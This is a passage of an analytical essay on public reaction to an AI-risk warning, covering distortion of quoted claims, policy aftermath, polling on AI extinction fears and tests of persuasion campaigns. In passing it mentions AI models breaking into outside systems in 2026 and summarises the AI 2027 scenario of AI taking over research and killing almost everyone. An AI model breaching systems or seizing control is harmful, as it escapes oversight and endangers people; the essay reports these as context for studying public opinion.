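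Serazio's own research also weighs against his view that the warnings serve as part of the sales pitch. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies therefore promise help with ordinary tasks when they pay for advertising. He says the warnings serve the pitch "intentional or not", so his claim is about their effect, but he gives no figures for customers or investors to support it.

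The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss. Hallas (2026) reports in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics feared the companies' push for safety rules would sideline American firms that favour open-source models. A large company can afford audits that would ruin a small one, whether or not its leaders sincerely fear extinction.

### The version that spread

Lambert defended Coxon's sincerity but regretted what the public had taken from the affair. He wrote that some of the most extreme views of AI risk "were the ones that reached the masses". He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating. He also doubts that using AI to build better AI will bring improvements as explosive as people in the laboratories expect, because he thinks human decisions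 and the allocation of resources will slow the process down.

The milder parts of Coxon's thread spread less widely. Gizmodo thought his central point was that competition could lead to AI that nobody can control, but it singled out the sentence about killing us all as his most powerful. Some claims changed further as people retold them.

| What the person wrote | A later version | Change |
|---|---|---|
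| Coxon: three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together | Fortune's headline: "3 years of working at the lab" | Two employers become one |
| Coxon: AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade | Tenbarge: "a good chance of killing us all" | A possibility becomes a likelihood |
| Hubinger: over 10 percent "within the next decade" | paddo's summary: over 10 percent "this decade" | The period shrinks from ten years to about four |
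| Hubinger: "not clearly on track" to solve alignment | Stanciuc: "not on a path to finding one" | Doubt becomes denial |

Each change makes the story simpler or more dramatic, much as Convergence Analysis predicted in 2020 for ideas that people copy from one another. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such changes were. Both Stanciuc and paddo also quoted Hubinger's estimate accurately.

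How extreme Hubinger's number was is also debatable. Up to about half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey had also given at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. His claim was stronger than most of theirs because he counted only the death of all humans within the next ten years, and it was also clearer. Benthall mocked Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and asked what could be similarly bad. Lambert, who complains that people mean very different things by existential risk, credited Hubinger for writing "kill all humans".

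The estimate is one person's judgement, and Hubinger did not explain how he reached it. His account of Anthropic's lack of a plan is better evidence, because it describes the state of work he leads.

### From September to the new Congress

The thread had some direct consequences. On 14 September, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that Coxon would appear the next day with Sanders and Steve Bannon at an event for "pro-human" AI. A week earlier, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Coxon. In Britain, according to Lichtenberg, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

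Sanders was already working on his bill to ban superintelligence when Coxon posted the thread, although he introduced it later in September. On the day of the thread, *Time* published an article about British and American lawmakers' plans for a ban. The bill therefore did not originate as a response to Coxon, but the publicity around the thread probably brought it more attention.

Amodei's response is harder to classify. On 12 September he published an essay calling for companies to pace the most advanced AI development. The thread very likely affected the timing, and he discussed Coxon on television the next day. However, founders of his company had already signed the July letter in favour of pacing, so the policy was not new. His proposal was also much milder than Coxon's. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had thought a temporary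 ban on better models might be necessary. paddo concluded that Amodei had lost nothing by agreeing with Coxon, but his agreement did make it difficult for Anthropic to dismiss the warning later.

President Trump at first largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted the companies' leaders at the White House and announced their voluntary safety accord. The public alarm may have influenced him, but so may the summer's break-ins, which had given the government a reason to ask about companies' internal controls regardless of Coxon's resignation. The comedian Jon Stewart mocked the idea of letting the industry regulate itself. In early October, IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) still mentioned Coxon's warning alongside the accord.

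In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), described AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties had campaigned. They spoke mainly about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Extinction was not a main theme, so it is hard to credit the thread with much influence on the campaign. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups in favour of AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly. Those groups had their own money and organisation, so their results do not measure Coxon's effect either.

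WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda from January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. The Democrats can hold those hearings because they won control of the committees, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The thread may have more influence on what the committees ask than on whether the hearings happen. Before September, a witness from Anthropic could have answered a question about superintelligence by saying in general terms that the company takes safety seriously. Now a member of Congress can read out Hubinger's statement and ask whether the company has a plan yet. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

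## How far the idea has spread: surveys, campaigns and experiments

Coxon's thread drew 169 million views, but a view shows only that a post appeared on a screen. Surveys are better evidence of what people believe, although the results depend heavily on the question asked. Americans have become more worried about AI in general, and most of the increase came in a single jump in 2023. One polling company has repeated the same question about extinction since that year, and Americans were no more concerned in April 2026 than in April 2023.

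### The Bass model and the jump of 2023

Frank Bass published his equation for the spread of new products in 1969. It separates people who adopt because of outside influence, such as news or advertising, from people who copy earlier adopters. The share of the population that newly adopts in each period is

(p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share who have already adopted, p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. The last part, 1 − F, is the share still left to adopt.

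Suppose a town has 1,000 people, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5. At first nobody has adopted, so the equation gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 100 new adopters. In the second period F is 0.1, and (0.1 + 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.135, so another 135 people adopt. In the third F is 0.235, and (0.1 + 0.1175) × 0.765 is about 0.166, so another 166 adopt. Imitation contributes more than outside influence in this third period, and by the end of it 401 people have adopted.

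The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks US adults each year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 people answered. The table compares the share who were more concerned than excited with two simple versions of Bass's equation, both starting from Pew's figure for 2021.

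| Year | Pew's result | Steady imitation (p = 0, q = 0.125) | One outside shock (p = 0.22 in 2023 only, q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% | 40% | 37% |
| 2023 | 52% | 43% | 51% |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 52% | 51% |

A model of steady imitation matches the 2026 figure, but it rises by about 3 points a year and misses the 2023 figure by 9 points. A model with a single shock is never off by more than a point. The comparison is a little unfair, because the year of the shock can be chosen after seeing the data, but there is an independent reason to choose 2023. Pew held its 2022 survey in December, just after ChatGPT's release, and its next one the following summer. GPT-4, the two open letters and Hinton's resignation all came between the two surveys, so the series cannot separate their effects.

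If the newly concerned people had persuaded others at the rate in the imitation column, the share would have reached about 60 percent by 2026. It plateaued instead, so either they persuaded few others or about as many people stopped worrying as started. Bass's equation cannot represent the second possibility because it has no term for people who give up what they have adopted.

The figures by age suggest that some people did stop being more concerned than excited. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64, but rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30. The recent rise among the young looks more like imitation. Their share rose 8 points in each of the last two years, which implies a q of about 0.34 and then 0.32. If that continued, it would reach about 63 percent in 2027. But two intervals are very little evidence,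 and a worsening job market could produce the same pattern. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026.

Pew asks about AI in daily life, so its question measures general concern rather than belief in extinction risk. A translator who is losing work and a teacher who is tired of essays written by chatbots may be more concerned than excited without having heard of superintelligence. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction but hopes for new medicines might answer that they are equally concerned and excited.

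Answers to other general questions have followed different trends. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The news site Semafor reports that the share who told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. The plateau in Pew's series may therefore be partly a result of its wording, since people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 had no way to report that they had become more worried.

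### One extinction question, repeated since 2023

Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare. The best series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov first asked this in April 2023, just after the pause letter, and repeated the question in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with matching wording.

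| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43%, up from 37% in March |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The smaller polls have margins of error of about 3 or 4 points, so the fall by late 2024 and the later recovery were probably real. The net change over three years was about zero. News coverage may explain the dip. In an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing for more public outreach, Wilson wrote that existential risk had mostly dropped out of major media coverage after the attention it received in 2023. If concern falls when coverage does, many people are probably reporting what they have recently heard rather than a settled belief.

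Critics said that the first poll had led people towards the answer, because an earlier question mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks". In response, YouGov moved that question later in the second poll, asked first about the end of humanity in general, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say that AI could not end the human race, which 10 percent did. The total was again 46 percent.

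Several of the nine causes listed concerned more respondents than AI did. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about world war, while 53 percent were concerned about pandemics and 52 percent about climate change. But 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so the threshold for saying one is "somewhat concerned" is evidently low.

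Only 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, fewer than when it named AI or nuclear weapons. This is inconsistent, because anyone who fears that either will end the human race should also fear the end itself. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. All polls about extinction from AI name the cause, so they probably overstate how much people worry about it unprompted.

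### How much of the rise is wording

The highest figures come from polls in September 2026, after Coxon's thread. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a headline figure of 73 percent for people concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

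Other recent polls gave figures from 16 to 69 percent, depending on the question. YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) measured concern about "AI dominating humans". The online magazine The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and its director of political data describes the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

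| What people said | Pollster and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 (1,128 adults) | 16% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 (3,008 registered voters) | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 (1,099 adults) | 45% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 (2,064 adults) | 63% |
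| Concerned about AI dominating humans | Verasight, July–August 2025 (1,509 adults) | 69% |
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |

The answer options matter as much as the question. Verasight's respondents could say they were "extremely", "very" or "somewhat" concerned, or "not at all". YouGov also offers "not very concerned", which 22 percent chose in April 2026. On Verasight's scale, many of those people would probably have chosen "somewhat", and adding all of them to YouGov's 45 percent would give 67 percent. The difference in scales could therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the two polls, even if people fear domination no more than extinction.

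Politico's result also depends on where one draws the line. Counting only people who saw a significant risk or near-certainty lowers the figure from 63 to 37 percent. Landymore (2026) reported the 63 percent under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although people can consider a risk moderate without being terrified. The same article reports that 22 percent saw very little risk or none.

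Adding a condition to a survey question can also raise the share of people who agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 Americans that autumn. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards could agree without being worried, and "significant harm" may mean something much less severe than extinction.

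In October 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Most thought that AI would surpass ordinary people and, in Android Central's (2025) words, "maybe even one day destroy us all". This summary does not distinguish people who think AI may destroy humanity from those who think it will, and "one day" sets no deadline. By contrast, Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 covered only the next ten years.

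On the repeated question, concern had not risen by April 2026. The 73 percent of September 2026 is 27 points higher than the 46 percent of April 2023, but it came from a new question, so the difference cannot show how much concern grew. Concern may well have grown over the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside systems and Coxon resigned. The two September polls were only about two weeks apart, so the ten-point difference between them must come largely from their questions.

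The one before-and-after comparison for that summer shows no increase in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life. When Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question, 53 percent expected more harm, compared with 55 percent in March. The question was not about extinction, so fear of that may still have risen, but the result is evidence against the idea that the thread made Americans more negative about AI in general.

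### A growing political gap

The national totals don't show that concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If about three in ten adults are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, the national share would have risen by about 6 points, which is a rough guide to how much of the apparent 27-point rise could be real.

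In late 2024, Democrats were more confident in AI than Republicans were. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were then confident that AI would act in the public interest. Trump then returned to office, promoted the AI industry and dismissed warnings about extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Democrats came to associate AI with the president.

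The gap is smaller on some questions. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. Landymore notes that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies online, found that political leaning had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but its measure combined concerns ranging from inequality to the suffering of AI systems.

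Wording can even reverse which party appears more worried about AI. When YouGov let people choose three causes of extinction in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats included AI. But 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for other causes. A Democrat could therefore be more afraid of AI than a Republican and still not pick it.

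### Belief and salience

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain adds that 25 percent believed in the danger but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

Those three figures fill in the rest of the table.

| | AI among top two issues | AI not among them | Total |
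|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Extinction not thought likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the people who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but voters who believed that AI will probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to prioritize it. Most of the voters who prioritized AI did not think extinction likely and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

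The headline on Jain's article, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. A person who cares about the danger may still fill the only two places on such a list with the cost of living and health care. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, on which opinion moved sharply after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected access to it. Many of the 27 percent may also not quite believe what they told the pollster, since someone who expected a fatal disease to reach their town, for example, would rarely put it third.

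An earlier survey, conducted in 2023 by the research group Rethink Priorities and cited by Wilson, had similar results. In it, 22 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72 percent of adults worried about AI risks little or not at all. Wilson concludes that people have not grasped the implications of what they believe. Another possible explanation, based on Rogers's idea of relative advantage, is that worrying does not protect the person who worries.

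People who worry about AI mostly worry about harms other than extinction. In April 2026, YouGov found that 18 percent were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63 percent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54 percent about privacy and 45 percent about AI replacing jobs. Even after Coxon's thread, 52 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

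Many people will support a policy without making the subject a priority. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31 percent wanted to continue. In Quinnipiac's, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. A legislator can read such figures as a sign that voters would support action. They are weaker evidence that voters would punish inaction, since that depends on how important the issue is to them. The Argument's poll predates the summer's break-ins and Coxon's thread, so AI may rank higher now.

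### The turn to mass outreach

Advocates had long preferred to address researchers, donors and officials rather than the general public, but in 2025 several groups began addressing the public too. Their reasoning, as Wilson sets it out, is that competition keeps companies from slowing down by themselves, that technical research may not be ready in time, and that governments act when enough voters demand it. Wilson thinks people are sceptical of AI risk mainly because they don't understand the risks, so explaining them should help.

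*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, became widely known. It describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years, and in one of its two endings the AI kills almost everyone. Vice-President Vance told an interviewer the next month that he had read it. Stories are easier to retell than arguments about utility functions, but the title gave a date, and many readers took the scenario as a firm prediction, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors had presented it as one plausible course of events.

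Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The "it" is superintelligence, and in the book the claim applies to a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares left that condition out of their title, much as the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy left out part of Yudkowsky's prediction in 2023.

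Campaigners also turned to video. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, released a YouTube film about *AI 2027* that drew several million views. ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid YouTubers to make videos about superintelligence and gave viewers an easy way to write to their legislators. Viewers already trusted these YouTubers, so ControlAI was in effect hiring opinion leaders, but it risked viewers coming to see them as paid promoters.

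In 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of different video makers. They multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and its relevance, then divided the result by the cost. If a video costs $100,000 and two million people watch ten minutes each, it gets 200 minutes of viewing per dollar. With scores of 0.5 for audience, 0.8 for fidelity and 1 for relevance, that becomes 80 adjusted minutes per dollar. The scores are matters of judgement, and the result measures attention per dollar without showing whether the videos changed anyone's opinion.

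Even a widely viewed video can change very few minds. If a video has 10 million views, repeat viewers, foreigners and children might account for 7 million of them, leaving 3 million American adults. If a third of those adults watch to the end, and 5 percent of that third become concerned about extinction, the video has changed 50,000 minds. That is about 0.02 percent of American adults, far too few for any national poll to detect.

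Answers to YouGov's repeated question are consistent with small direct effects. Concern rose from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. But even a million American readers would have been less than half of one percent of adults, so the scenario could have caused the rise only through the news coverage and conversations that followed. The film and the book appeared after June, and by April 2026 concern had risen only 2 more points, which is within the margin of error. A campaign may still matter if it reaches a few legislators or journalists, or recruits people to work on the problem.

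### Do the messages change minds?

Wilson tested four short texts on 100 Americans. One reported experts' warnings, and another explained how an AI might pursue its goals too literally. A third compared people in charge of a superintelligence to a child who has inherited a company and must hire adults to run it, and the last told a story of gradual loss of control. Each person spent about three minutes reading one text, then answered two questions about how it had affected their views.

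After the text about superintelligence, 52 percent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Across all four texts, 79 percent said they had become at least somewhat more concerned. Wilson concluded that the pilot had confirmed that influencing people's views of AI risk is very feasible.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. About 25 people read each text, so the 52 percent is 13 people, and the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Five of the 25 were Wilson's friends and relatives. The pilot had no control group that read something unrelated. Participants judged their own change of mind right after reading a text plainly meant to alarm them, and many will have given the answer they thought was wanted. Nobody questioned them again.

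Wilson also misread a Cohen's f of 0.228, a measure of effect size, as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. In this analysis, Cohen's f measures how much concern differed between readers of the four texts, not whether reading any of them made people more concerned than reading none. The story of gradual loss of control had the highest average score, but differences of that size between the texts would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time.

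An experiment in the second 2023 poll by YouGov found a much smaller effect, though it tested a weaker message. The company randomly divided 1,000 people into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The control group saw only the question.

| What people read before the question | Support a pause | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
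| More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause and fear "profound risks" | 61% | 19% |
| The same, with critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

Support was 4 points higher with the warning, but the margin of error was about 7 or 8 points, so the warning may have had no effect. The poll gave people one sentence about a letter rather than a three-minute article, and they may already have heard of the letter. Still, if YouGov had used Wilson's method and asked people whether the sentence had made them more supportive, far more than 4 percent would probably have said yes.

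In Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about that risk. This is the strongest evidence that warnings about AI can have an effect, but the experiments do not show how long the effect lasted.

Research on other subjects suggests that the effect may have faded quickly. In 2006, political scientists persuaded a campaign for governor of Texas to run about $2 million of advertising at times and places chosen at random. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect mostly disappeared within a week or two. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck later tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people and found that they moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Most viewers of those advertisements already had opinions about the candidates. People have thought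 less about AI, so both a first message and a later opposing one might move them more.

The effects of personal conversation can last longer. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami, and that the effect lasted at least three months. This may not hold for beliefs about future machines, but the result supports the fidelity model's case for channels in which people can answer back.

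A proper test of Wilson's texts would be inexpensive, at around $5,000. To detect a 5-point difference reliably, researchers would need about 1,570 people who read a text and as many who read something unrelated, and they would have to ask both groups the same question about AI without mentioning the text. The estimate assumes about $1.57 per person, the rate Wilson paid for 80 of the participants ($125.71 in total). Questioning everyone again a month later might double the price.
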